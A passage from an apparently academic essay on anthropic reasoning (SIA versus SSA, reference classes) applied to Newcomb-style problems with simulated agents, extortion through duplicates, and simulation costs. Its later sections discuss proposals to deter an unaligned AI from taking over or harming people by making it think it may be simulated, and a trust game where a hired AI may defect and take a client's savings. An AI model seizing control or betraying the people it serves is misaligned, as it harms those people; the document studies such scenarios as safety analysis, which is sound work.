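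This problem arises for anyone whose losses have no upper limit, whatever they believe about heads and tails. It doesn't arise with the predictor, because the agent there cares only about the real agent's money, which never exceeds M + K. A halfer can therefore face an infinite expected number of simulations without making such trades.

A better defence of SIA is to look at the decision itself. *The Ultimate Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a forum discussion of a case where the expected number of wakings is infinite, begins to do this. One reader works out that a halfer can assign a probability of 1/3 to an even number of coin tosses, but sees no sensible answer for a thirder and suspects that the infinity may be to blame. Another commenter agrees that the key is to turn the puzzle into a decision problem.

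If just one simulation decides what goes in the box, then under any limit on the hardware, the agent's credence that it is that simulation equals its credence that it is real. A causal decision theorist who uses SIA therefore takes one box whenever M exceeds K. Raising the limit shrinks both credences but doesn't change the decision. If the agent instead used the values that these credences approach as the limit rises, it would be certain that it was a simulation with no effect on the box, and it would be indifferent between the two acts even with a million dollars at stake.

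The agent can avoid this by comparing the acts before dividing by the expected number of agents. The pivotal simulation then contributes M, the real agent contributes −K and the others contribute nothing. The total is M − K, which equals the gain from the advance plan. The agent still makes the same choice, but it loses the belief behind that choice, because an agent that never divides has no credences about which agent it is. The method also works only if the total effect of the agents' choices is finite. If the predictor added a dollar to the box for every simulation that took one box, the total would be infinite. The advance plan would then have infinite expected value, but so would a plan to one-box only one time in a thousand, so the two plans would look equally good.

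## Who counts in the reference class

SSA gives no credences until someone chooses a reference class, and so far the class has contained only the agents who face the boxes. If the predictor is right three times in four, the agent's credence that it is the simulation can be anything from 0 to nearly 1/2, depending on the class. With M at $1,000 and K at $400, that range is wide enough to change the agent's choice.

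### Adding bystanders

The smallest class leaves out simulations. The agent is then certain it is real and expects to lose $400 by taking one box, so it takes both. But a reference class must include everyone who shares the agent's evidence, so the agent could use this class only if it thought simulations had no experiences.

If the class contains only the agents with the same evidence, the credence is 1/4, as before, and the agent again takes both boxes.

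Now suppose that B guards stand outside the building however the coin lands. They know that they are not at the boxes, but they count as members of the class. The class then has B + 1 members on heads and B + 2 on tails. SSA divides each world's probability of 1/2 equally among its members. The agent knows that it isn't a guard, so it drops the guards' shares and rescales the three that are left:

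Credence of being the simulation = [1 ÷ (B + 2)] ÷ [1 ÷ (B + 1) + 2 ÷ (B + 2)] = (B + 1) ÷ (3B + 4)

The credence in being real is the remainder, (2B + 3) ÷ (3B + 4). With these prizes, the causal gain from one-boxing is therefore 200(B − 1) ÷ (3B + 4) dollars.

| Guards B | Credence in tails | Credence of being simulated | Gain from one-boxing at K = $400 | One-boxes if K is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
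| 0 | 50% | 25% | −$50 | $333 |
| 1 | 57.1% | 28.6% | $0 | $400 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | +$20 | $429 |
| 10 | 64.7% | 32.4% | +$53 | $478 |
| 100 | 66.4% | 33.2% | +$65 | $498 |

The agent is exactly indifferent with one guard and takes one box with two. Yet the guards receive no money and don't affect the boxes, and planning to one-box is better by $100 regardless of the number of guards.

### Why people with no stake matter

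Including the guards in the reference class makes being at the boxes evidence about the coin, as including outsiders did for Sleeping Beauty. With two guards, a random member of the class has a 1/3 chance of being at the boxes if the coin lands heads and a 2/4 chance if it lands tails, so being there favours tails by 3 to 2. As the number of guards grows, this ratio approaches the 2 to 1 that SIA gives.

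Since SSA differs from SIA only in dividing by the size of the class, the two agree whenever the class is the same size in every world. A large class brings SSA close to SIA because the class sizes in the two worlds, B + 1 and B + 2, are nearly equal. A small class can make them agree exactly. If the class included a single guard who was on duty only on heads, it would have two members in each world, and the SSA credence would be exactly 1/3.

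Bostrom derives the same limit for Sleeping Beauty in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of his 2002 book, assuming that the number of outsiders doesn't depend on the coin. If the number does depend on the coin, the SSA credence can be higher or lower than the SIA credence. Suppose the predictor hires two technicians on tails to run the simulation. The reference class then has one member on heads and four on tails, and the agent's credence that it is simulated falls to 1/6. If the predictor hires them on heads instead, the credence rises to 3/8. With that credence, the agent takes one box whenever K is below $600, although one-boxing is the better plan only when K is below $500.

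Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* offers another way to understand the guards' influence, by linking the reference class to the people an agent cares about. Suppose an agent wants the highest average wealth in the class and knows that the simulation will choose as it does. One-boxing gains $600 on tails, shared among B + 2 members, and loses $400 on heads, shared among B + 1. Without guards, the average gain is $300 and the average loss is $400. With one guard both are $200, and with two the gain is $150 and the loss about $133. This agent switches to one-boxing at the same number of guards as the causal reasoner in the table, and the two would match whatever the prizes. Caring about the average gives an agent a reason to count the guards, but the causal reasoner has no such reason because it wants only the real agent's money.

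### Observer-moments and short simulations

Bostrom then applied SSA to observer-moments, brief segments of an observer's life. In *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of the book, he proposes reasoning as if one's present moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in the reference class. His example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only person who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another without remembering the move. At any time, Mr. Amnesiac's credence that he is in the first room should be 2/3. The length of a moment doesn't matter if all moments are equally long.

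A short simulation need not be negligible, even though Neal expects the predictor to end it soon after the simulated agent chooses, while the real agent may live for decades. An agent that is choosing knows that it is choosing, so the class can be limited to the minutes spent choosing. If the simulation runs only for the minute of the choice, the real agent also spends just one minute in that situation, and the credence of being simulated is still 1/4.

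If the class includes the rest of the real agent's life, those other minutes have the same effect as the guards. For a life of L minutes, B is L − 1 and the credence is L ÷ (3L + 1). An agent that existed for two minutes would be indifferent at K = $400, and one that existed for three would take one box. Over a human lifetime, the credence is almost exactly 1/3, even if nobody else exists. Bostrom finds a similar effect in his version of Sleeping Beauty, where her credence in heads is 2/5 when the class contains all of her own moments and nobody else's.

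A longer simulation has the opposite effect. If it runs for t minutes, including the minute of the choice, the class has L members on heads and L + t on tails:

Credence of being the simulation, while choosing = L ÷ (3L + t)

If the predictor simulates the agent's whole life, t equals L and the credence returns to 1/4. At K = $400, the agent takes one box only if the simulation lasts less than half as long as its real life. A longer simulation makes the agent less cooperative, although the extra years don't change the effect of the simulation's choice. Including the rest of humanity in the reference class would almost remove this effect of length, because the class would be nearly the same size in both worlds.

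The choice can also depend on how one measures time. Neal's predictor runs its simulation faster than real life, so it might simulate a minute of thought in one second. Bostrom suggests dividing observers into segments of equal subjective time, measured by the amount of thinking and experience. The simulated minute then counts as a full minute, whereas by the clock it would count for only a sixtieth of the real one. Using clock time, with only the choosing minutes in the class, the credence of being simulated would fall to 1/122, and the agent would take both boxes for any K above about $8. Bostrom says nothing else in his discussion depends on subjective time, but the choice here does. For the causal reasoner, neither measure seems relevant, because a simulated choice fills the box once however long it takes.

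### Why Bostrom lets the class vary

Bostrom came to reject the widest class, which contains every observer who ever lives, because of what it implies about chance events. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he imagines that Adam and Eve are the first two people and know that having a child will lead to billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, they will have been the first two of billions, which is a very unlikely position for a random observer. Adam should therefore be almost certain that a deer will come.

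In another story, a scientist called Joe is the only observer so far. A quantum device has a one-in-ten chance of producing a zero, and any other result will create ten thousand clones of him. If Joe uses the widest reference class, he should be about 99.9% sure of a zero.

Bostrom denies that these cases show that SSA implies magical powers. Adam's resolution is a sign that a deer will come, not a cause of it, and Adam would turn out to be wrong. Bostrom nonetheless finds the advice deeply counterintuitive.

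An agent at the boxes could make the same kind of resolution. Suppose nobody else exists, and the agent resolves to create a million people if it later learns that the coin landed heads. The resolution has no effect on the coin or the boxes, but with the widest reference class it makes the agent almost certain of tails and raises its credence that it is simulated to nearly 1/2. The agent then takes one box even at K = $600, where two-boxing is the better plan.

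The narrowest class, containing only observers with exactly one's own evidence, can keep scientific observations from counting as evidence. Bostrom describes two equally likely theories about three people in separate rooms. The first says that two have black beards and one has a white beard, and the second reverses these numbers. Someone who finds that they have a black beard should favour the first theory by 2 to 1. But with the narrowest class, everyone in the class has a black beard under either theory, so the observation doesn't favour either one. Cosmologists would have the same problem in a very large universe, with this class or with FNC.

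Bostrom therefore wants a class between these extremes, and allows it to change as an observer learns more. In his main example, a coin toss creates a black-bearded and a white-bearded person on heads, but only a black-bearded person on tails. They spend an hour in the dark and then see their beards. With a single class for all their moments, someone who sees a black beard should lower their credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Bostrom avoids this by putting the moments when someone knows they have a black beard in a class of their own. He argues that the usual rule for updating doesn't forbid this, because a person in the light has also lost the information that the present moment is one of the dark ones. He claims only that such a class is rationally permissible, not required.

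These limits don't settle what to do at K = $400. Widening the narrowest class to include agents at the boxes with slightly different experiences gives it some of the variety Bostrom requires. But each simulation adds as many of these moments as the real agent does, so the credence stays at 1/4. Adding guards to the class raises the credence towards 1/3. Bostrom lets people who want to keep Beauty's credence at 1/2 exclude outsiders, provided they accept the consequences for their other beliefs.

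### The charge of arbitrariness

With so much freedom, a reasoner can choose whichever class gives the answer they want. Joe Carlsmith makes this charge in a series of posts ending with *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021). In one of his cases, a coin toss decides the jacket colors of a million people. On heads all the jackets are red, and on tails one is red and the rest are blue. Someone who sees that their jacket is red should be very confident of heads. But if people with red jackets have a class of their own, as the black beards did, their credence in heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom would have to use different classes in two very similar cases.

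Bostrom tentatively suggests that the class should contain the moments that are applying the same rule of reasoning, which might explain the difference between some of his own cases. A person with a white beard in the coin example knows that the coin landed heads and has nothing left to work out, whereas everyone in the three rooms is still unsure which theory is true. But the suggestion doesn't help with the jackets, because anyone in blue knows that the coin landed tails. It would also make the agent's choice at the boxes depend on whether the guards were wondering about the coin or thinking about something else.

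Bostrom's main reply is the comparison with a Bayesian prior, which Neal rejected. Bostrom suggests that an anthropic argument is scientifically rigorous if it works for every reference class a reasonable person could use. The Doomsday argument fails this test because it needs an unusually wide class. By the same standard, the argument for one-boxing is rigorous when K is below about $333, because the agent takes one box with any fixed number of guards. Between $333 and $500, the choice depends on the class. It is reasonable to call the argument less rigorous in that range, but the agent still has to choose.

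Cosmologists have looked for firmer rules. *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) recommends assuming that we are typical of any class we belong to, unless there is evidence to the contrary. But an agent with two guards outside belongs to the class of choosers and also to the wider class of choosers and guards. Its credence in tails is 1/2 if it assumes it is typical of choosers, but 3/5 if it assumes it is typical of the wider class. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) treats both the class and one's likely place in it as explicit assumptions, so the agent still has to supply them.

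*Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) gives a more definite rule, which is to include exactly those observers one could be, given one's background information. The agent must then decide which of its information is background. If the background includes the fact that the agent is at the boxes, the reference class excludes the guards and the credence is 1/4. If the background is only the rules of the game, which the guards also know, the reference class includes them.

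There is also an argument for including people who aren't at the boxes. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, the class must be at least as large as the group the question is about. To estimate what proportion of people in the UK are Welsh, Alice needs a class that covers the whole UK, because a class containing only herself gives the wrong result. By analogy, an agent that wants to know how many people are at the boxes shouldn't use a class in which everyone is at the boxes. A halfer can answer that the agent's question is about a coin, not about a share of an existing population.

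A causal reasoner could instead choose the class that makes the best advance plan acceptable. For this to work at every K, the class must be the same size on heads and tails. But SSA then gives the same credences as SIA, which the reasoner could have used without choosing a class.

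## Buying or extorting cooperation by running many simulations

A predictor simulates an agent to forecast its choice. Someone who wants to change that choice could also run simulations, rewarding each simulated agent that complies or punishing each one that refuses. An agent that can't tell whether it is one of these simulated agents may then give in. So far, we have assumed that a simulated agent cares only about the real agent's payoff. Most of the threats and offers below work only if each agent cares about what happens to itself, so we now assume this unless we say otherwise.

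### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. A group called the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the same message. If Dup doesn't go through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the force never lies. He doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he cares what happens to himself, and he might be Dup.

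Elga argues that he should give the two possibilities equal credence. In a simpler case, researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no bearing on the duplication. When Al wakes, he should give heads 10%, and he should still do so if he learns that he is Al. Elga's controversial claim is that heads should also keep its 10% if Al learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. If Al's credence in being Al is a, this means that

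0.1a ÷ [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1

The equation holds only if a is 1/2. To defend the claim, Elga supposes that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Either way, someone was certain to wake up feeling just like this, so waking is no evidence about the coin. Anyone who was 90% sure of being Al in the original case would have to give heads 50% on waking in this case.

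One objection is that Dr. Evil should trust his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga compares him with O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car who wakes at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first time. O'Leary remembers no earlier waking, but this doesn't show that it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two o'clock either. Dup has all of Dr. Evil's memories too, so they are good evidence of what happened to Dr. Evil but not of whether the person remembering is Dr. Evil.

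In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to lead to incoherent views in paradoxical cases. If Dr. Evil has no basis for assigning particular odds to being a duplicate, he has no definite credence in it to weigh against his plans. The objection matters even more when there are many duplicates, because adding copies reliably increases the pressure on an agent to cooperate only if the agent divides its credence evenly among them.

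SIA and SSA both give Dr. Evil a credence of 1/2 in being Dup, because the duplicate certainly exists. A causal reasoner therefore surrenders if torture would be worse than giving up the plan. If the force had made a thousand duplicates, he should surrender even if torture were only slightly more than a thousandth as bad as giving up the plan.

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, but isn't entirely comfortable with this. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences, and arranging for them to be tortured if they surrendered. The force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

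### When the simulations may not exist

Elga's principle applies only to positions within a single world. If Dr. Evil suspected that the force was bluffing, he would also have to weigh worlds with a duplicate against worlds without one, which SIA and SSA do differently.

Suppose a partner runs n simulations with probability q and otherwise runs none. A simulated agent gains b by complying, and the real agent, who exists either way, loses c. The gain b may be a reward, an escape from punishment or a mixture of the two. For a causal reasoner, the expected gains from complying are:

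Gain under SIA = (qnb − c) ÷ (1 + qn)

Gain under SSA = [n × (qb − (1 − q)c) − c] ÷ (n + 1)

A reasoner that uses SIA complies when qnb is greater than c, so however small q and b are, it will comply if n is large enough. Increasing n isn't always enough to make a reasoner that uses SSA comply, because its credence that it is simulated never exceeds q. However large n is, it complies only if qb is greater than (1 − q)c.

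The table shows the difference when q is 0.001 and both b and c are $1,000.

| Simulations n | SIA: credence of being simulated | SIA: gain from complying | SSA: credence of being simulated | SSA: gain from complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.1% | −$818 | 0.1% | −$998 |
| 1,000 | 50% | $0 | 0.1% | −$998 |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | +$818 | 0.1% | −$998 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | +$998 | 0.1% | −$998 |

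The reasoner gives in under SIA once there are more than 1,000 simulations. It never gives in under SSA, because qb ($1) is less than (1 − q)c ($999).

The partner can still persuade a halfer by raising the stakes. If b is $2,000,000, a single simulation is enough. Further simulations add little because they can at most double the halfer's credence in being simulated, which is q/2 with one simulation and approaches q as the number of simulations grows.

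This protection also depends on a small reference class. Suppose the class includes B bystanders who exist in any case and know that nobody is making them an offer. The condition for persuading the halfer then becomes (B + 1)qb > (1 − q)c. With 9,999 bystanders and the prizes in the table, the halfer complies once there are 1,111 simulations, nearly as few as under SIA. A halfer whose reference class includes the whole human population is therefore about as easy to pressure as an SIA reasoner, unless the simulations would greatly enlarge that population.

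Whether the SIA reasoner is wrong to give in depends on what it wanted before it was copied. If it cared equally about every copy that might exist, complying would be the best advance plan exactly when qnb exceeds c, so SIA gives the right answer. If it cared only about the original, the best plan would be to refuse however many copies there were, but selfish copies wouldn't follow that plan. Changing the credences would not remove this conflict between what the agent wanted before copying and what each copy wants afterwards.

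### When only the real payoff counts

Now suppose again that every copy wants only the real agent's money, and that the simulations together determine one prize. For example, the predictor might run n simulations with probability q and fill the box with a probability equal to the share that take one box. Each simulated choice is then worth M ÷ n. With SIA, the causal gain from one-boxing is

[qn × (M ÷ n) − K] ÷ (1 + qn) = (qM − K) ÷ (1 + qn)

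The number of simulations cancels in the numerator, so it can't change the choice. Running a thousand times as many simulations makes the agent far more confident that it is simulated, but also makes each simulated choice a thousand times less important. A halfer, however, becomes less willing to one-box as n grows, as it did when the predictor added idle simulations.

A predictor can bring back the pressure by filling the box only if all the simulations take one box. Suppose it is certain to run ten simulations, M is $100 and K is $500. An agent that always one-boxes gets $100, while one that always two-boxes gets $500. But an agent that expects all its copies to one-box calculates the gain from doing the same as

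(10/11) × $100 − (1/11) × $500 ≈ $45

Each simulated agent correctly believes that it could lose the whole prize by two-boxing. The agent counts this loss ten times, although there is only one prize. Always one-boxing is therefore ratifiable, even though it earns $400 less than always two-boxing. SIA and SSA give the same result because the number of simulations is certain.

The result is consistent with the theorem about exact copies. If every copy one-boxes with probability p, the advance payoff is 100p¹⁰ + 500(1 − p) dollars. It falls from $500 at p = 0 to about $83 at p = 0.93, then rises to $100 at p = 1. Cooper and colleagues' test for ratifiability considers only small changes in policy, and no small change from always one-boxing raises the payoff.

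A predictor that requires unanimity can therefore induce an agent to give up $500 for a prize of $100, or for an even smaller prize if it runs more simulations. It must still get the agent to expect its copies to one-box. Always two-boxing is also ratifiable, because one simulation can't fill the box if the others take both. If the agent expects its copies to one-box but is uncertain whether the predictor runs simulations at all, the formulas for selfish agents apply, with M in place of b and K in place of c. Running many simulations can then make up for a small chance of simulation under SIA, but not under SSA.

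### Simulations as a deterrent for AI

In a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Rolf Nelson suggested using this kind of pressure on a rogue AI. People with no power over the AI would try to convince it that it might be in a simulation run by a powerful friend of theirs, who would reward it for treating them well and punish it for treating them badly.

Nelson's main example involves two programmers, Alice and Bob, who toss a coin to decide who will build an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, but Bob would accidentally build one that cares only about its own reward signal. Nelson models Bob's AI on AIXI-tl, an idealised design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate Bob's, giving it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. If the simulated AI doesn't leave people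 reasonable freedom, the friendly AI will cut off its reward.

Bob's AI expects a reward of 1 from taking over the real world and ignoring people's interests, and 0.999 from taking over but leaving them free. If it gives credence s to being in Alice's simulation, ignoring people's interests has an expected reward of 1 − s and leaving them free has an expected reward of 0.999, so it should leave them free whenever s is above 0.001.

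In this example, the simulation and the real AI never exist in the same world, because only one programmer wins. If Alice wins with probability q and her AI runs n simulations, the conditions for compliance are:

- SIA: qnb > (1 − q)c
- SSA: qb > (1 − q)c

For a halfer, the number of simulations makes no difference. But with a fair coin and one simulation, both principles give s = 1/2, which is 500 times what Nelson needs. Nelson's AI weights hypotheses by description length instead of using either principle, so each additional bit halves its credence. With these rewards, the deterrent works as long as describing the simulated AI's position takes at most about ten bits more than describing the real one's.

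Nelson thought the strategy had a small but not negligible chance of working, and listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before thinking about simulations. Its designers might have given it an axiom that its world is real. It might have a goal of never being manipulated by rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals. The strategy would also fail if the AI couldn't predict that the friendly AI would keep its word, because Nelson's version of the design assigns no reward to any future it can't compute. Nelson suspected that Elga, in Dr. Evil's position, would not surrender.

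### Simulations as payment

Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes offering rewards instead of threatening punishment. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, it would use some of its resources to simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI. Some of the simulated AIs would have other goals and take over. The simulators would give such an AI ten planets in the real universe if it committed to never harming the people on its Earth, and did so before it was clever enough to test whether its world was real. Otherwise, it could expect a server to run on at best.

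A real AI that accepted the deal would lose the use of one planet (c), and a simulated AI that accepted would be rewarded with ten (b). An AI that values planets equally should therefore comply if its credence of being simulated is above 1/11. Matolcsi proposes running more simulations if humanity's chance of success turns out to have been low. If the AI thinks that chance was 1%, ten simulations are enough to persuade it with SIA. With SSA, no number of simulations is enough at that reward, and the simulators would have to offer each AI more than 99 planets instead.

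SSA gives the same answer as SIA if the AI believes that both outcomes happen, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and weights each branch by its probability. The simulated and real AIs then belong to one larger world, so the AI counts every simulation under either principle.

Matolcsi was responding to Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), which argues that an AI makes a deal only when its partner's behaviour depends on its own. If people released an AI because it looked fairly trustworthy, they would also release a traitor that looked the same, so the AI would gain nothing by being honest. Matolcsi's simulators avoid part of this problem because they reward the AI only after checking that it has made a binding commitment. If they couldn't tell a real commitment from a fake one, b would be zero.

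In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares says that the number of simulations is irrelevant and that the proposal is really a trade between civilisations that survive and AIs that win elsewhere. Matolcsi partly agrees. If an AI simply maximises expected planets, it shouldn't matter whether the simulators give ten planets each to a million simulated AIs or ten million planets to one. Matolcsi prefers running a million simulations because an AI that reasons less consistently may respond more strongly to a high probability of being simulated. However, if humanity had a 1% chance of success, a halfer would be persuaded by an offer of ten million planets in one simulation but not by ten planets in each of many, however many there were.

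Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about whether survivors would have enough resources for the trade. Soares calculates that if survival had required 75 quantum coincidences, each with an even chance, the survivors could give up all their matter and still not secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so poor, and replies that if they were, working on AI safety would make almost no difference either. Even with good odds, the survivors might not have enough to offer if sparing people slowed the AI's expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could lose the AI up to a hundred-millionth of all reachable resources, far more than ten planets, but thinks that survivors could compensate it for this too.

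One commenter points out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, rewarding young AIs for ignoring humanity. If AIs win more often than people do, they would also have more resources for this. This is Elga's brain race on a larger scale. Matolcsi replies that the rewards take more resources than the simulations, and that some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to keep one.

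Other commenters doubt that anyone alive today could bind their successors to pay, since humanity, once safe, would gain nothing by handing over the ten planets. Matolcsi concedes that no promise made today can be truly binding, but expects people to keep one that costs them only a tiny fraction of their wealth. Another comment adds that a young AI wouldn't know whether humanity would pay, and would still take the deal if it put the chance at 50%. Halving the chance of payment halves b, which reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), a later forum proposal, responds to Soares by describing simulators who remove evidence of the outside world even from mathematics and logic.

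### Changing the odds by creating bystanders

A reasoner that uses SSA with a wide reference class is open to a kind of pressure that doesn't affect one that uses SIA. Bostrom describes a world government in the year 2100 that learns of a series of possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. For each burst that occurs, it resolves to found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live by m. With every human in the reference class, a burst would make it m times less likely that a random person would live as early as 2100. The probability of a given burst therefore falls to

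(0.9 ÷ m) ÷ [(0.9 ÷ m) + 0.1] = 9 ÷ (9 + m)

If m is 1,000, the probability is about 0.9%. SIA cancels this shift, as it does in the Doomsday argument, and the probability returns to 90%.

Like Adam's resolution about the deer, this plan is only a sign of what will happen. On an ordinary view of causation, a causal reasoner therefore has no reason to adopt it, while an evidential reasoner would adopt it if the bursts were bad enough. But a causal reasoner's beliefs change when someone else adopts such a plan, and a partner could exploit this.

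In the earlier example, q is 0.001 and both b and c are $1,000, so no number of simulations persuades a halfer. Suppose the partner now promises to run two simulations with probability q, and otherwise to create 2,997 people who know that nobody is making them an offer. If the halfer includes these people in its reference class, it divides its credence in the world without simulations among them and itself. This makes it just confident enough of being simulated to comply. An agent using SIA would still refuse, because it expects only 0.002 simulations.

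The trick works only if the halfer is almost certain the partner will keep its promise. If there is a 1% chance that the partner is lying and will create nobody, the possibility of being real and facing a liar outweighs the possibility of being simulated by about 15 to 1, and the halfer refuses. Promising more simulations wouldn't help, because a lying partner would run none of them. Bostrom makes a related point about the world government. If SSA is right, we should think it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be able to carry out such a plan, because we would then be either among the very first of an enormous number of people or witnesses to an extraordinary series of coincidences.

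### Refusing to comply

An agent could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If the partner can foresee this and threatens only agents that would comply, an agent that refuses is never threatened and loses nothing, while one that complies loses c, so refusing is the best plan in advance. But a causal reasoner that has already received the threat treats q as fixed and gives in whenever that is the better choice under the formulas. It therefore has to commit to refusing beforehand, and even then the policy doesn't deter a partner that would carry out its threats regardless.

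An agent that refused every proposal would also lose good offers. The value of b doesn't distinguish offers from threats, because a reward of $1,000 for complying and a fine of $1,000 for refusing give a simulated agent the same incentive. Matolcsi suggests asking whether the simulated AI is better off for having been created. By that standard, ten planets for those who comply and a server for the rest is an offer, while Dup's situation is clearly a threat.

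Dr. Evil's defence, which is to create copies of oneself, can work with few copies when the partner's simulations are uncertain. An agent with SIA that faces a 0.1% chance of 10,000 simulations expects ten of them. If it has ten copies of its own that would each lose $1,000 by complying, they offset the partner's expected ten, and the $1,000 cost to the real agent makes refusing the better choice. The agent knows that its own copies exist, so each one counts for as much as a thousand of the partner's possible simulations. This works only if the agent cannot tell whether it is one of its own copies.

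Limiting how much any agent can gain or lose protects a halfer, because a partner can't raise b enough to make up for a small q. It doesn't protect a selfish reasoner that uses SIA, because the partner can increase n instead. That reasoner would have to limit the total value it places on its copies' payoffs, and it would then no longer be purely selfish. Even that limit fails if the partner demands unanimity, because each copy may believe the whole amount depends on its choice.

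A better defence for a reasoner that uses SIA is to be more sceptical of larger claims, since a liar can claim a million simulations as easily as a thousand. If the agent's prior probability q that the partner will run n simulations is never more than 1/n, then qn is never more than 1, and the agent never complies when b equals c. Ken Olum suggested a similar penalty for theories that imply enormous universes. The penalty is easier to justify here, because the partner benefits if the agent believes the claim. But the defence weakens if the agent can inspect the partner's computers, because a machine that can run a thousand simulations can often run two thousand.

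The agent should also consider simulators who might want it to refuse. Suppose that with probability q₁ there are n₁ simulations that pay b₁ for complying, and with probability q₂ there are n₂ that pay b₂ for refusing. A reasoner with SIA then complies only if q₁n₁b₁ − q₂n₂b₂ is greater than c. With no evidence about what simulators want, it has little reason to expect the difference to favour complying. Matolcsi says the main reason for publishing the proposal was to give a future AI such evidence by showing that some people intend to pay.

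## What simulations cost and how many are worth running

So far, we have treated q as a fixed property of the predictor. If simulations use up the predictor's resources, it would rather choose q, and would pick the lowest value that gets the agent to take one box. That value depends on the agent's anthropic rule.

Let M be $1,000 and K be $400, and write r for K/M, which is 0.4. The predictor fills the box at random whenever it doesn't simulate. A causal reasoner with SIA takes one box once q is above r, or 40%. For a causal reasoner with SSA whose reference class contains only the agents at the boxes, the earlier condition r < q ÷ (2 − q) rearranges to

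q > 2r ÷ (1 + r)

With r at 0.4, this is about 57%. At $50 a simulation, the predictor pays an average of $20 per encounter for the SIA reasoner's cooperation and $28.57 for the SSA reasoner's. The SSA reasoner's cooperation costs almost twice as much as the SIA reasoner's when K is tiny compared with M, and only slightly more when the two prizes are close. A wider reference class also narrows the gap. With ten bystanders in the class, the cost of the SSA reasoner's cooperation falls to $21.05.

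An evidential reasoner with SIA costs less than either, at $12.50, because it takes one box once q is above r ÷ (2 − r), or 25%. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, point out that someone who could choose an AI's decision theory might deliberately pick this pairing. But as in the earlier examples, such an agent also one-boxes when two-boxing is the better plan.

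### Why one copy is enough

Suppose the predictor runs n simulations whenever it simulates, and copies the choice made in one of them. The table shows the lowest rate of simulating that secures cooperation, and its cost per encounter.

| Simulations n | SIA: rate needed | SIA: cost | SSA: rate needed | SSA: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | $20 | 57.1% | $28.57 |
| 2 | 40% | $40 | 66.7% | $66.67 |
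| 3 | 40% | $60 | 72.7% | $109.09 |
| 10 | 40% | $200 | 88% | $440 |

With SIA, the second copy adds $20 to the cost and doesn't affect the choice. With SSA, adding it is worse, because the predictor also has to simulate more often. Running many copies doesn't give the agent more reason to cooperate here, because every copy again wants only the real agent's money.

### The temptation not to simulate

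These prices assume that the predictor actually simulates that often, but the agent can't see whether it has. Once the agent is sure to take one box, the predictor learns nothing new from a simulation and saves $50 by skipping it. An agent that foresees this will expect no simulations and take both boxes. The predictor may therefore have to simulate at random, and the agent will sometimes take both boxes.

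*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this problem with a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the AI first and hire it only if it will cooperate. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

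| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice trusts the AI blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble would defect, so Alice walks out. With simulation, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. In thousands of dollars, Bobble earns 25 by cooperating and 150 times the chance of blind trust by defecting, so it is willing to do either only if Alice trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates the other 5/6. If Bobble defects with probability d, blind trust is worth 25 − 125d to Alice and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d is 7%. Alice then expects to make $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

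How often Alice simulates depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If a simulation cost $1,000 instead of $7,000, Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, but Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%. This equilibrium disappears if a simulation costs more than $20,000. At $7,000 there is also a bad equilibrium, in which Bobble defects at least 72% of the time and Alice walks out without simulating.

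Kovařík and colleagues prove that when simulation takes few enough resources, it makes possible an outcome that is better for both sides whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. Simulation can also do harm, as in their example of two people considering a business in which one would protect the profits with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password with few resources, the first would never agree to the venture.

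### When the agent chooses afresh in each run

Self-locating credences play no part in that model. Bobble settles the AI's act once, before any simulation, and the simulation reveals that very act.

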